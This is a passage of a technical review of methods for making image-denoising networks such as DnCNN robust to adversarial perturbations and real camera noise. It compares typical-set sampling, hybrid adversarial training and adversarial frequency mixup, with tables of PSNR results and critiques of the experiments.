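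Ning and colleagues argued that adversarial perturbations push the noise slightly outside this shell, into a region where the network has had no training. A perturbation raises the noise level most when it points in the same direction as the noise. With 3 grey levels per pixel, it can raise the level from 25 to 28, or to about 27.5 if no single pixel may change by more than 3. Even the smaller increase is about seven times the usual chance variation in a 50×50 patch. A perturbation at right angles to the noise would raise the level only to √(25² + 3²) ≈ 25.2, which is within that variation.

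The theorems give the size of a larger typical set that contains the noise after any permitted perturbation, which puts an upper limit on how far an attack can move the noise. They do not prove that the perturbations found by an attack leave the original set, or that leaving it causes the denoiser to fail. The evidence for both claims is experimental.

### Training on the outer edge of the shell

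If attacked noise lies in a slightly larger shell, training could cover that shell directly. The sampling method works as follows:

1. Draw a noise pattern at the training level and compute its log density.
2. Draw another pattern at the same level and compute its log density.
3. Keep whichever of the two has the lower density.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until there have been K new draws.

Ning and colleagues then mixed these selected patterns with ordinary Gaussian noise in the training set, testing two ratios. TS-Preserve uses two parts ordinary noise to one part selected noise and is meant to keep the original quality. TS-Defense uses equal parts and is meant to be more robust. They renamed the method TSS in the journal version, published in the *SIAM Journal on Imaging Sciences* in 2025.

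The density of white Gaussian noise falls as its length increases, so the least probable of the K + 1 patterns is the longest one. The 2024 version does not specify K, but for patches of 50×50 pixels at 25/255, the longest of 10 patterns has an average level of about 25.5, the longest of 100 about 25.9, and the longest of 1,000 about 26.1. The length of white Gaussian noise is independent of its direction, so the selected pattern is otherwise ordinary white noise. Typical-set sampling is therefore almost the same as adding some training images with slightly stronger white noise.

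Ning and colleagues also tested the simpler alternative of replacing the attack with random noise during training, mixing noise of 25/255 with noise of 25.5/255 or 26/255. The table gives the average PSNR of DnCNN on Set12 at 25/255, first on Gaussian noise and then under two attacks, one that limits the length of the perturbation and one that limits the change at each pixel.

| Training noise | Gaussian | Length limit | Pixel limit |
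|---|---|---|---|
| 25 only | 30.39 | 29.62 | 29.51 |
| 25 and 25.5 | 30.40 | 29.92 | 29.82 |
| 25 and 26 | 30.38 | 30.09 | 30.02 |
| TS-Preserve | 30.39 | 30.09 | 30.02 |
| TS-Defense | 30.35 | 30.22 | 30.19 |

TS-Preserve and the mixture of 25 and 26 are practically identical in all three columns, but Ning and colleagues report that TS-Preserve trained faster. It finished within 100 passes through the data, while the mixture typically needed about 200. TS-Defense goes further, cutting the damage from the attack with the pixel limit from 0.88 to 0.16 dB while losing only 0.04 dB on Gaussian noise.

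Other networks gave similar results. Under the attack with the pixel limit, TS-Defense cut the loss from 1.12 to 0.21 dB for CTNet, from 1.08 to 0.08 dB for DeamNet, and from 0.94 to 0.33 dB for the blind DnCNN-B. It lowered their scores on Gaussian noise by 0.04 to 0.19 dB.

Ning and colleagues report that TS-Preserve also slightly improves denoising of Gaussian noise. The gains are 0.003 dB for DnCNN and 0.008 dB for DeamNet, far too small to be evidence of improvement when the paper's baselines vary by half a decibel between experiments. DnCNN-B gained 0.18 dB, which is still within that variation.

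### Has typical-set sampling matched adversarial training?

Ning and colleagues present their method as an alternative to adversarial training, which they say improves robustness but reduces performance. Their experiments do not include an adversarially trained network. The nearest comparison is their 2023 experiment, in which training on an equal mix of ordinary and attacked images reportedly cut DnCNN's loss from about 0.8 to 0.1 dB. That is about as good as TS-Defense, but the 2023 figures are ambiguous and the two experiments used different test images.

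The choice of attack is a more serious problem. Ning and colleagues tested every network in the comparison on two sets of pictures attacked using DnCNN. They apparently never tested the networks trained with typical-set sampling on perturbations computed for those networks' own parameters. This can make a large difference, since DnCNN-B lost 0.94 dB to the DnCNN perturbations but more than 4 dB to its own in the 2023 experiments. The 0.33 dB that DnCNN-B lost after TS-Defense therefore doesn't measure its worst case. Krainovic and colleagues avoided this problem by attacking each jittered network directly.

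The results establish that a denoiser trained for a single noise level is brittle when the noise is slightly stronger. Training with slightly stronger noise removes most of the damage from transferred perturbations and has almost no downside. This supports the theory for networks such as DnCNN and explains why these networks share a weakness despite their different designs.

### Noise inside the shell that a denoiser cannot remove

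The theory fails for blind networks. DnCNN-B was originally trained on noise levels from 0 to 55, which cover every shell up to a radius of 55√m. A perturbation of 3 grey levels cannot push noise of 25/255 out of that range, yet perturbations computed for DnCNN-B degrade its denoising far more than slightly stronger noise would.

ObsAtk is an even clearer case, because Yan and colleagues reduced the Gaussian noise so that adding the perturbation did not raise the total noise level. The networks had trained on noise levels from 0 to 25/255, yet they lost as much as 6.5 dB on attacked images with a total level of 15/255. Training on stronger random noise cannot fix this weakness, because the attack does not make the noise stronger.

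The typical set does not distinguish between patterns of the same length, which matters for camera noise. The density of white Gaussian noise depends only on its length, so these patterns are equally typical, whatever they look like. For example, with four pixels and a noise level of 25, the patterns (25, −25, 25, −25), (50, 0, 0, 0) and (25, 25, 25, 25) all have a sum of squares of 2,500 and therefore the same density. The last pattern, a uniform increase in brightness, belongs to the typical set at any picture size and for any ε, although no denoiser trained on zero-mean noise could be expected to remove it.

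Correlated noise can be typical in the same sense, yet a filter that reduces white noise may not reduce it at all. Suppose the pixels in each 2×2 block share one random value drawn at level 25. This noise has the same average energy as white noise at that level. In a 50×50-pixel patch, its root-mean-square value usually lies within about 0.7 of 25, so many samples fall in the same thin shell. But a filter that averages each block reduces white noise from 25 to 12.5 grey levels and leaves this noise at 25.

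This doesn't contradict the theorem that white noise almost always lands in the typical set. The set also contains patterns that white noise would practically never produce, so a network trained on white noise gets no training on them. Noise outside the typical set isn't necessarily harmful, either. The definition excludes noise that is too short as well as noise that is too long, but in Ning and colleagues' map, moving the image against the direction of its noise did not make the output worse.

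Ning and colleagues tested only Gaussian noise and computed perturbations, and left other noise distributions and real photographs for future work. Random frequency mixup alters photographs that already contain camera noise, whereas typical-set sampling and jittering change the strength of the training noise but leave it white. If typical-set sampling or jittering helps a Gaussian denoiser on camera photographs, the most likely reason is that the denoiser smooths more, and training it at a higher noise level could do the same.

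## Does training on attacked Gaussian noise help with real camera noise?

Collecting pairs of noisy and clean photographs takes a lot of work, and large sets are often unavailable in fields such as medical radiology and high-speed photography. In 2022, Yan and colleagues therefore tested whether attacks during training could replace real noise. They trained DnCNN on clean pictures with added Gaussian noise, attacked the noisy pictures during training, and tested it on photographs with real camera noise. Their method, hybrid adversarial training (HAT), scored 2.0 and 2.7 dB higher than normal training on two test sets and 6.2 dB higher on the third. In 2024, another group retrained HAT and came within 1 dB of the original scores on the first two sets, but scored almost 5 dB lower than the original on the third.

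### The experiment

Yan and colleagues trained separate networks for different test sets. For PolyU and CC, they took clean pictures from the Berkeley segmentation dataset and added Gaussian noise with levels from 0 to 25/255. For the smartphone pictures in SIDD, they used clean pictures from SIDD-small, a reduced version of the SIDD training data, and raised the maximum noise level to 50/255. They did not use the real noisy versions of these pictures that SIDD-small also contains. HAT used α = 2 and an attack budget of 5 grey levels per pixel.

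They compared HAT with normal training, adversarial-only training, and three methods that need no training set: BM3D, Deep Image Prior (DIP) and Noise2Self (N2S). DIP fits a new network to each noisy picture and stops before the network learns to reproduce the noise, which in this test meant stopping after 2,000 updates. N2S learns to predict pixels from their surroundings and ran for 1,000 updates per picture. The table gives the average PSNR in decibels. The last row shows the result for a network trained on the real noisy pictures in SIDD-small.

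| Method | PolyU | CC | SIDD |
|---|---|---|---|
| BM3D | 37.40 | 35.19 | 25.65 |
| DIP | 36.08 | 34.64 | 26.89 |
| N2S | 35.37 | 34.33 | 26.51 |
| DnCNN, normal training | 35.86 | 33.56 | 27.20 |
| DnCNN, adversarial-only | 36.77 | 34.49 | 27.08 |
| DnCNN, HAT | 37.82 | 36.26 | 33.44 |
| Trained on real noise | – | – | 33.50 |

Compared with normal training, HAT lowers the typical error per pixel from 4.1 to 3.3 grey levels on PolyU, from 5.4 to 3.9 on CC and from 11.1 to 5.4 on SIDD. Chance differences between training runs are too small to explain this. Over three runs, the standard deviation was 0.70 dB for the normally trained networks on SIDD and at most 0.06 dB for HAT on any of the three sets.

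*Image-to-Image MLP-mixer for Image Reconstruction* (2022) reports an average PSNR of 24 dB for SIDD's noisy pictures, or about 16 grey levels of noise. The normally trained network's training included Gaussian noise of that strength, but the network still left an error of 11 grey levels on SIDD. HAT's 33.44 dB is close to the 33.98 dB that a normally trained colour DnCNN reaches on the Berkeley photographs with Gaussian noise of 15 grey levels. The photographs differ, so this is only a rough comparison, but it suggests that HAT removed smartphone noise almost as well as DnCNN removes the noise it was trained on.

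### How strong are the baselines?

The normally trained DnCNN is a weak baseline on PolyU and CC. BM3D, a 2007 method that needs no training, beats it by about 1.5 dB on both sets and also beats adversarial-only training. Only the HAT-trained DnCNN outperforms BM3D, by 0.4 dB on PolyU and 1.1 dB on CC, so much of HAT's gain over normal training only brings DnCNN up to BM3D's level.

On SIDD, HAT scores 7.8 dB higher than BM3D, but that lead depends on the noise level given to BM3D as an input. If the level is too low, BM3D leaves noise in the picture, and Yan and colleagues do not report which level they used. BM3D's score of 25.65 dB is less than 2 dB above the average for SIDD's noisy pictures, so a better setting might have raised it considerably.

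DIP and N2S also have difficulty with camera noise. N2S relies on neighbouring pixels having independent noise, but in camera pictures this noise is correlated, so N2S could predict it along with the picture. Both methods are slow because they train on every new picture, whereas a HAT network needs only one pass.

Yan and colleagues left out some baselines that would have been more informative. One is a DnCNN trained on simulated camera noise, which, like HAT, needs no real noisy pictures. Another is normal training at several maximum noise levels, which would show how much of HAT's gain comes from stronger smoothing.

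It is also unclear whether all three versions of DnCNN were trained on the same noise in the SIDD experiment, because the paper gives the maximum level of 50/255 only for HAT. If the other two networks kept the usual maximum of 25/255, they were not trained for the noisiest smartphone pictures, and part of HAT's 6.2 dB would come from its wider range of noise levels.

### Varying α and the attack budget

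In an appendix, Yan and colleagues varied the two main settings of HAT and tested the resulting networks on PolyU and CC. They first changed α, the weight of the movement penalty. Scores on camera noise and robustness to attacks both peaked at an α of about 1 or 2, and the camera noise scores fell at lower and higher values. They concluded that good robustness usually goes with good results on camera noise.

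This is weaker evidence than it may seem, because only one setting, α, changed. A very large α ruins the network's output on any input. Both measures improve at first as α increases and must get worse once α is too large, so each will peak at an intermediate α even if neither causes the other.

Yan and colleagues then kept α at 2 and tried budgets from 0 to 11 grey levels per pixel. With a budget of zero, which amounts to normal training, the network removed camera noise poorly. Performance improved with larger budgets but began to decline above 7. They attributed the decline to perturbations that no longer resemble natural noise.

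The budget experiment changed only the budget, so it shows that the movement penalty affects results on camera noise, but not that the perturbations have to be adversarial. In the linear denoiser used earlier to explain HAT, the penalty acts like extra noise, and random zero-mean perturbations of the same length would produce exactly the same denoiser. With α = 2, budgets of 5, 7 and 11 correspond to extra noise of 7.1, 9.9 and 15.6 grey levels. Results may therefore peak at a moderate budget only because camera noise needs somewhat more smoothing than the normally trained network applies, while too much smoothing removes detail.

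To separate the two explanations, researchers could replace the computed perturbation in HAT's penalty with a random one of the same length. If the gain on camera noise disappeared, that would mean the attack had caused it. Nobody seems to have published this test.

These experiments and the main results both use PolyU and CC. Choosing settings on the test images makes the final scores slightly too high, but the bias is probably small compared with gains of 2 dB or more, since several settings worked well. There is no comparable experiment on SIDD, where HAT's gain is largest.

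### Does robustness to attacks explain the gain?

If robustness to attacks is what helps with camera noise, the more robust network should also do better on it. The table compares the gains over normal training, in decibels. The first column shows the gains on colour photographs (BSD68) under attack, at a total noise level of 25/255 with a budget of 5.

| Training | BSD68 under attack | PolyU | CC | SIDD |
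|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial-only | 0.23 | 0.91 | 0.93 | −0.12 |
| HAT | 0.58 | 1.96 | 2.70 | 6.24 |

Results on PolyU and CC roughly fit this prediction. HAT's gain under attack is 2.5 times that of adversarial-only training, and its gains on camera noise are 2.2 and 2.9 times as large. The close match is partly luck, because the ratio under attack is only 1.5 with an attack budget of 7. HAT's gain is still larger in all these cases.

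Something other than measured robustness probably accounts for most of HAT's lead over adversarial-only training on SIDD. Under attack, HAT is only 0.35 dB better, which is 8% less squared error. On SIDD it is 6.36 dB better, which is less than a quarter of the squared error. Adversarial-only training also makes a network somewhat more robust to attacks with this budget, but it gives no gain on SIDD.

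However, the comparison is indirect. The networks attacked on BSD68 were trained on Berkeley photographs with noise up to 25/255, and HAT used α = 1. The HAT network for SIDD was trained on other pictures, with noise up to 50/255 and α = 2. Yan and colleagues did not report how the SIDD networks performed under attack. HAT may have made its SIDD network far more robust while adversarial-only training did not, and attacking both networks would show whether this happened.

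Stronger smoothing does not easily explain the difference between HAT and adversarial-only training either. For the linear filter in the previous section, with a budget of 5, adversarial-only training has the same effect as adding noise of 12.1 grey levels, compared with 7.1 for HAT at α = 2. Adversarial-only training should therefore smooth more, but it scores lower on all three camera sets. A neural network may behave differently from the linear filter, and HAT also has the advantage of training on ordinary noisy images.

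Yan and colleagues explained the gain by arguing that a denoiser trained on the worst perturbation near each training image can also handle other noise in that neighbourhood. Adversarial-only training uses the same kind of perturbation, so this argument cannot explain why only HAT improved on SIDD.

### Is HAT as good as training on real noise?

Yan and colleagues also trained a denoiser on the pairs of real noisy and clean images in SIDD-small and used its performance as the target. It scored 33.50 dB on SIDD, and HAT scored 33.44 dB without training on any real noise. In his thesis summary, Yan described HAT's noise removal more generally as comparable to that of denoisers trained on real noise.

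The comparison means little if 33.50 dB is a poor score for a network trained on real noise, and it appears to be. A DnCNN trained on the larger SIDD-Medium set, discussed in the next section, reportedly scored 38.62 dB. Its squared error would be less than a third of the error at 33.50 dB, which is too large a difference to call HAT comparable.

But SIDD scores are comparable only if the tests match. *Learning to Translate Noise for Robust Image Denoising* (2024) used SIDD validation images of 256×256 pixels. Yan and colleagues also tested on the validation set but do not give the size or number of the images, so the two scores may not come from the same test.

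How researchers divide SIDD into training and test pictures also matters. *Image-to-Image MLP-mixer for Image Reconstruction* trained networks on real pairs from eight of SIDD's ten scenes and tested them on the other two. A U-Net scored 33.13 dB and the best network 33.66 dB, very close to the 33.50 dB of Yan and colleagues' reference network. Yan and colleagues used SIDD's own training and validation sets, which probably share scenes because there are only ten, so their network should have had an easier task than denoising unfamiliar scenes.

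*Transfer CLIP for Generalizable Image Denoising* (Cheng, Liang and Tan, 2024) provides better evidence. It reports SIDD validation scores for several denoisers, including 34.76 and 34.79 dB for two trained only on simulated camera noise. A score of 33.50 dB is therefore not an upper limit for methods without real training noise, although both networks are much larger than DnCNN and so do not show what a DnCNN trained on real pairs could achieve. HAT matched one particular network trained on a small set of real pairs, and Yan's thesis claims more than that result supports.

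### An independent attempt to reproduce HAT

Cheng and colleagues also retrained HAT, in what seems to be the only published independent test of it on camera noise. They used DnCNN with clean, high-resolution photographs from DIV2K and Gaussian noise from 0 to 50/255, and tested the same network on all three camera sets. The table compares their results, in decibels, with the original results and those of three other denoisers they trained on simulated camera noise.

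| Denoiser | PolyU | CC | SIDD |
|---|---|---|---|
| HAT, Yan and colleagues | 37.82 | 36.26 | 33.44 |
| HAT, Cheng and colleagues | 37.25 | 35.27 | 28.58 |
| MaskDenoising | 24.78 | 25.63 | 33.14 |
| DIL | 37.65 | 36.10 | 34.76 |
| CLIPDenoising | 37.54 | 36.30 | 34.79 |

MaskDenoising randomly disables parts of the network's computation during training, so that the network learns to reconstruct the picture's content. DIL trains on several distortions at once to find features that none of them affect. CLIPDenoising, Cheng and colleagues' own method, uses part of CLIP, a large network trained to match pictures with text.

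On PolyU and CC, the retrained HAT scored 0.57 and 0.99 dB lower than the original. It was 1.4 and 1.7 dB better than Yan and colleagues' normally trained DnCNN, but only about level with their BM3D. Cheng and colleagues did not test a normally trained DnCNN on camera noise, so we cannot tell from their results how much HAT added. Different clean pictures or a wider range of noise levels might also have improved a normally trained network.

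On SIDD, the retrained HAT scored 28.58 dB, 4.86 dB below the original and only 1.4 dB above Yan and colleagues' normally trained network. Its structural similarity, a measure of how well local patterns match the clean picture, was 0.570 out of 1, compared with 0.848 or more for the other three denoisers. Such a low value suggests the network left much of the noise in the pictures.

A faulty implementation could explain this, but a separate test makes that less likely. Cheng and colleagues trained another HAT network on Gaussian noise from 0 to 25/255, following the original code and settings. It scored 30.54 dB on colour Berkeley photographs with Gaussian noise of 25/255, against 30.98 dB for Yan and colleagues' HAT, and 31.37 dB on Kodak24, against 31.83 dB. These shortfalls of under half a decibel are noticeable, but only a tenth of the difference on SIDD.

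Both groups used a maximum noise level of 50/255 for HAT on SIDD, so the main known difference is the clean training pictures. Yan and colleagues took theirs from SIDD, and these probably showed some of the test scenes, while Cheng and colleagues used DIV2K. Familiar scenes could make denoising easier, but to explain the difference in results they would have to help HAT far more than Yan and colleagues' normally trained and adversarial-only networks, which apparently had the same advantage and still scored only about 27 dB. Cheng and colleagues do not give their value of α for this test, so it may also have differed.

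Running the original code on both sets of clean pictures would be the quickest way to resolve the disagreement. The conference version by Yan and colleagues refers readers to the full-length paper for the code, but that paper does not appear to contain a link. Cheng and colleagues say they followed HAT's source code, so they must have had some version of it.

HAT is at a disadvantage against the other three denoisers because it trained on plain Gaussian noise and they trained on simulated camera noise. Cheng and colleagues produced that noise by adding brightness-dependent noise to simulated raw data and then imitating the processing inside a camera. HAT's network is also much smaller, with 0.67 million parameters against 16.6 million for DIL and 19.5 million for CLIPDenoising. If Yan and colleagues' original scores are right, HAT still matches DIL and CLIPDenoising on PolyU and CC.

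### A good score on SIDD may come at a cost elsewhere

MaskDenoising's results show why SIDD alone is a poor test of how well a denoiser carries over to real camera noise. MaskDenoising scores 4.6 dB higher than the retrained HAT on SIDD but 12.5 dB lower on PolyU, where its typical error is almost 15 grey levels. *IDF* (2025) reports a milder reversal, in which a denoiser called CODE scored slightly higher than IDF on PolyU and on the photographs by Nam and colleagues, but lower on SIDD.

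*InDeed* (2025) also found that MaskDenoising did very well on SIDD and much worse on PolyU. It attributes this to the training noise, which had a fixed level of 15/255, close to SIDD's own, and concludes that SIDD did not test that network on unseen noise. That conclusion is too strong, because noise of the same strength can still be of a different type. Yan and colleagues' DnCNN, whose normal training also included noise of this strength, scored only 27.20 dB. But a network that always removes about the right amount of noise for SIDD can do well there without being able to adapt to cleaner pictures.

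The same could be true of the original HAT network for SIDD. Yan and colleagues trained it separately from the network for PolyU and CC and did not report its scores on those two sets. If it smooths every picture strongly, it would score well on SIDD but blur the cleaner pictures in PolyU. The retrained HAT was used on all three sets and did well on the cleaner two but poorly on SIDD. Testing the original SIDD network on PolyU would show whether it works well on both sets.

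### Unseen noise made by computer

Cheng and colleagues also tested HAT on types of artificial noise it had not been trained on, which avoids doubts about the clean references for real photographs. The next table gives the PSNR on colour Berkeley photographs for a DnCNN trained only on Gaussian noise at 15/255 and for HAT trained on levels from 0 to 25/255. For the four unseen types at the bottom, it gives results at the strongest level tested.

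| Test noise | DnCNN | HAT | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian, 15/255 | 33.78 | 33.22 | −0.56 |
| Gaussian, 25/255 | 29.89 | 30.54 | +0.65 |
| Gaussian, correlated between pixels | 25.91 | 26.39 | +0.48 |
| Poisson | 24.37 | 26.61 | +2.24 |
| Speckle | 28.65 | 29.97 | +1.32 |
| Salt-and-pepper | 26.53 | 27.55 | +1.02 |

Speckle noise is random variation multiplied by the picture's brightness, and salt-and-pepper noise turns random pixels black or white. HAT is ahead on all four unseen types. It is also ahead at the weaker noise levels and on the three other sets of test photographs.

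HAT's wider range of training noise levels could account for much of this lead. Yan and colleagues also trained a DnCNN on the same range as HAT, but without attacks. It scored 31.25 dB on these photographs with Gaussian noise of 25/255, which is 1.36 dB more than the DnCNN trained only at 15/255. Only HAT's gain on Poisson noise is clearly larger than 1.36 dB. Poisson noise is strongest in the brightest areas of a picture, so a wider range of training levels may help with it too.

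Correlated noise is the closest of these types to what a camera's processing produces, and HAT's gain is smallest on it, between 0.2 and 0.9 dB across all four sets of photographs and three noise levels. MaskDenoising, trained only at 15/255, scores 26.72 dB on the correlated noise in the table, slightly more than HAT. These results do not show the large improvement that Yan and colleagues found on SIDD. They also include no DnCNN trained normally on the same noise levels, so they cannot establish that the attacks caused even the smaller gains.

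## Does it still help when the training noise is already real?

Many denoisers train on SIDD's pairs of real noisy and clean photographs, but these come from only five smartphones, and the denoisers often do worse on pictures from other cameras. In 2024, Ryou, Ha and colleagues, in *Robust Image Denoising through Adversarial Frequency Mixup*, tested whether adversarial training helps when the training noise is real. HAT had raised scores on camera noise when the training noise was Gaussian, but adversarial training on SIDD lowered DnCNN's average on five unseen test sets from 37.81 to 37.18 dB. Training against a different adversary, which can only reshape the noise already in the photograph, raised the average to 38.56 dB.

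### PGD training on SIDD

Ryou and colleagues trained DnCNN on SIDD-Medium and tested it on SIDD's validation set and on five sets from other sources: PolyU, CC, HighISO (pictures taken at high sensor sensitivity), and two sets named after the iPhone and Huawei phones that took the pictures.

Ryou and colleagues used a slightly altered DnCNN. They removed its constant terms, a change that earlier work had found to help with unfamiliar noise levels. They also removed its rescaling layers, because the network performed better without them.

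Adversarial training with PGD lowered the score on every set, by 0.26 dB on Huawei, 0.31 dB on PolyU, 0.61 dB on iPhone, 0.82 dB on CC and 1.15 dB on HighISO. The average drop of 0.63 dB means about 16% more squared error. When Ryou and colleagues repeated their method with different random seeds, its average gain had a standard deviation of 0.11 dB. If PGD training varies about as much, the drop is unlikely to be due to chance.

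The kind of adversarial training that failed is much less clear. Ryou and colleagues describe it in one sentence, saying that PGD computes perturbations of the input image and the network then learns to remove them. They do not state the attack budget, the number of PGD steps or the training loss in the paper, its supplement or their code repository's instructions. It is also unclear whether they also trained the network on ordinary noisy images.

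The perturbation budget could matter a great deal here. The normally trained DnCNN's typical error on the five sets is only 2.6 to 4.2 grey levels per pixel. Mądry and colleagues' usual limit for classifiers, 8 grey levels, would allow perturbations two to three times that size. A network that learns to remove such perturbations could easily remove fine detail too. The result might have been different with a budget of 1 or 2 grey levels.

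The training lowered the network's score on SIDD by only 0.19 dB, so it did not damage the network in general. Ryou and colleagues did not attack the finished network, so nobody knows whether it had become robust to attacks. DnCNN did worse on unseen cameras after training with one PGD recipe, whose settings are unknown, but other PGD recipes might not have the same effect.

### Adversarial frequency mixup

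Ryou and colleagues' alternative, adversarial frequency mixup (AFM), makes training images harder without adding a free-form perturbation. It uses the Fourier transform F, which describes a picture as a sum of wave patterns. Low frequencies are gradual changes across the picture, and high frequencies are changes from one pixel to the next. For each noisy training image y, the method works as follows:

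1. Denoise y with the current network to get f(y).
2. Compute the Fourier transforms of y and f(y).
3. Give both images and the magnitudes of both transforms to a second, smaller network, which outputs a mask m with a value between 0 and 1 for each frequency.
4. Mix the two transforms according to the mask and convert the result back into a picture:

y_hard = F⁻¹( m · F(y) + (1 − m) · F(f(y)) )

The mixed image takes each frequency from the noisy image where m is 1 and from the denoised image where m is 0.

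This is the same as filtering the noise. Write n̂ = y − f(y) for the noise that the denoiser has removed. Since F(y) = F(f(y)) + F(n̂), the expression in brackets is F(f(y)) + m · F(n̂), and therefore

y_hard = f(y) + F⁻¹( m · F(n̂) ) = f(y) + h ∗ n̂

Here h is the inverse transform of the mask, and ∗ is convolution, which replaces each pixel of n̂ with a weighted sum of the pixels around it. Every mask therefore filters the estimated noise and leaves the denoised picture unchanged.

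The formula also explains why Ryou and colleagues mix a noisy image with its own denoised version. Mixup, a common training method for classifiers, ordinarily combines two different images. With ordinary mixup, the filter would act on the difference between two scenes, and the result would not look like a photograph with a new kind of noise.

This adversary has far less freedom than PGD. No mask value exceeds 1, so the filter can weaken but not strengthen any frequency of the estimated noise. The same filter applies everywhere in the image and to all three colour channels. It can change how strongly errors in neighbouring pixels are correlated but cannot, for instance, brighten the noise along one edge.

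However, the estimate n̂ also contains some image detail. If the denoiser has wrongly removed some fabric texture, that texture is part of n̂, and the filter weakens it too. The network then has to restore detail that is partly missing from its input, so y_hard may be difficult partly because it is blurred.

### An example with two frequencies

A two-pixel image has only two frequencies, a low one equal to the average of the two values and a high one equal to half their difference. Suppose the noisy values are (112, 92) and the denoised values are (100, 96), so the estimated noise is (12, −4). Suppose also that the mask is 1 for the low frequency and 0.25 for the high one.

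| | Noisy | Denoised | Mask | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 102 | 98 | 1 | 102 |
| Half-difference | 10 | 2 | 0.25 | 0.25 · 10 + 0.75 · 2 = 4 |

The mixed pixels are 102 + 4 and 102 − 4, or (106, 98). Filtering the noise directly gives the same answer. The estimated noise has an average of 4 and a half-difference of 8. The mask keeps the average and reduces the half-difference to 2, so the new noise is (6, 2), and adding it to (100, 96) gives (106, 98).

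The two errors had opposite signs and now have the same sign. The noise is weaker, with a sum of squares of 40 instead of 160, but averaging the two pixels removes only a fifth of it, compared with four fifths of the original noise. Errors that neighbouring pixels share look more like part of the picture. A network that estimates the noise level from the differences between neighbours would also underestimate that level here and might smooth too little.

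The opposite mask, 0 for the low frequency and 0.75 for the high one, turns the noise into (6, −6). Averaging removes this noise completely, even though its sum of squares is 72, nearly twice that of the hard version.

### Training the two networks

The denoiser and the mask network have opposing goals. The denoiser should do well on both the ordinary image and the mixed one, so it minimizes

L_D = −PSNR(f(y), x) − λ · PSNR(f(y_hard), x)

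The mask network should make the mixed image hard to denoise. It minimizes

L_mask = PSNR(f(y_hard), x) − γ · PSNR(f(y_easy), x)

where y_easy is the picture made with the opposite mask, 1 − m. The second term rewards masks whose opposites are easy to denoise. Ryou and colleagues found that it helps to prevent trivial masks.

They set λ = 0.8 and γ = 0.3. With these values, a 1 dB gain on the hard image offsets a loss of up to 0.8 dB on the ordinary image when training the denoiser. For the mask network, a 1 dB drop on the hard image offsets a loss of up to 3.3 dB on the easy image.

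Each training iteration updates the networks in turn:

1. Hold the mask network fixed, create y_hard, denoise it, and update the denoiser to lower L_D.
2. Hold the denoiser fixed, denoise y again with the new parameters, create y_hard and y_easy, and update the mask network to lower L_mask.

Like the equal mixture but unlike HAT, L_D compares both outputs with the clean image. PGD runs a new search for every image, whereas the mask network gradually learns which filters cause problems and produces a mask in a single pass.

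The mask network has two versions. The element-wise version, AFM-E, produces a separate mask value for every point of the transform. Its values were similar at points of the same frequency, whatever the direction of the wave. The band-wise version, AFM-B, therefore divides the transform into 100 rings around its centre and produces one value for each ring.

Ryou and colleagues give training times of 0.22 and 0.92 seconds per iteration for DnCNN, and the longer time must be the one with AFM-B. Over the full 200,000 iterations, AFM-B would raise training time from about 12 hours to about 51. The finished denoiser runs at its normal speed because the mask network is needed only in training.

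### Which part of the method helps?

To find out which parts of the method matter, Ryou and colleagues trained DnCNN in several other ways. Random frequency mixup is AFM-B with random mask values instead of learned ones. Spatial mixup is AFM-E applied to pixels instead of frequencies, so the mask sets how much noise each pixel keeps. Dropout and input masking switch off parts of the network's computation at random, and CutMix pastes patches from one training picture into another. The table gives the average PSNR in decibels.

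| Training | SIDD | PolyU | CC | HighISO | iPhone | Huawei | Unseen average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 38.62 | 37.36 | 35.69 | 37.85 | 39.87 | 38.26 | 37.81 |
| Dropout | 37.27 | 37.20 | 35.17 | 37.46 | 39.88 | 38.13 | 37.57 |
| Input masking | 37.83 | 36.67 | 34.54 | 37.75 | 39.67 | 37.75 | 37.28 |
| CutMix | 38.59 | 37.42 | 36.23 | 38.00 | 39.75 | 38.39 | 37.96 |
| PGD adversarial training | 38.43 | 37.05 | 34.87 | 36.70 | 39.26 | 38.00 | 37.18 |
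| Spatial mixup | 38.46 | 37.31 | 36.13 | 38.26 | 39.65 | 38.23 | 37.92 |
| Random frequency mixup | 38.53 | 37.53 | 36.39 | 38.41 | 40.02 | 38.49 | 38.17 |
| AFM-E | 38.41 | 37.73 | 36.78 | 39.18 | 40.39 | 38.46 | 38.51 |
| AFM-B | 38.35 | 37.75 | 36.84 | 39.17 | 40.65 | 38.39 | 38.56 |

Random frequency mixup, which has no adversary, raises the average on unseen noise by 0.36 dB, almost half of AFM-B's 0.75 dB gain. Varying the noise spectrum therefore helps on its own. Learned masks add the other 0.39 dB. They beat random masks by the most on HighISO, where the difference is 0.76 dB, but do slightly worse on Huawei.

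The adversary's contribution depends on the settings, though. Ryou and colleagues varied λ and γ one at a time and measured the unseen average of AFM-B:

| λ (with γ = 0.3) | Unseen average | γ (with λ = 0.8) | Unseen average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 38.13 | 0 | 38.30 |
| 0.5 | 38.44 | 0.2 | 38.40 |
| 0.8 | 38.56 | 0.3 | 38.56 |
| 1.0 | 38.33 | 0.4 | 38.04 |

All of these settings beat normal training, but with λ = 0.2 or γ = 0.4 the learned masks do no better than random ones. Without the easy image (γ = 0), the learned masks beat random ones by only 0.13 dB. The chosen values are the ones that score best on the test sets, so the result looks a little better than it would on new cameras. Random frequency mixup may not have had the same tuning. An adversary probably helps more than random masks, but perhaps by less than 0.39 dB.

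The difference between AFM-E and AFM-B is well within the variation between random seeds, and so is spatial mixup's 0.11 dB gain. AFM-E scores 0.59 dB higher than spatial mixup, and the only difference between the two methods is that AFM-E mixes frequencies instead of pixels.

AFM-B lowers DnCNN's score on SIDD from 38.62 to 38.35 dB. The loss is modest given the gain elsewhere, but it matters to anyone who needs a denoiser only for the phones in the training set.

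### Other networks

Ryou and colleagues also applied AFM-B to three larger denoisers, two of them in reduced versions to save computation.

| Network | SIDD, normal | SIDD, AFM-B | Unseen, normal | Unseen, AFM-B | Unseen gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DnCNN | 38.62 | 38.35 | 37.81 | 38.56 | 0.75 |
| CBDNet | 38.35 | 39.27 | 38.25 | 38.58 | 0.33 |
| MPRNet (reduced) | 39.55 | 39.41 | 38.02 | 38.56 | 0.54 |
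| NAFNet (reduced) | 39.84 | 39.81 | 37.27 | 38.27 | 1.00 |

All four denoisers improve on average, although CBDNet loses 0.12 dB on the iPhone set. CBDNet also gains 0.92 dB on SIDD itself. A method for reducing overfitting to SIDD would not normally improve results on SIDD, so the normally trained CBDNet may have been trained poorly. Much of NAFNet's large gain comes from the iPhone set, where it improves by 2.35 dB, compared with an average of 0.68 dB on the other four sets.

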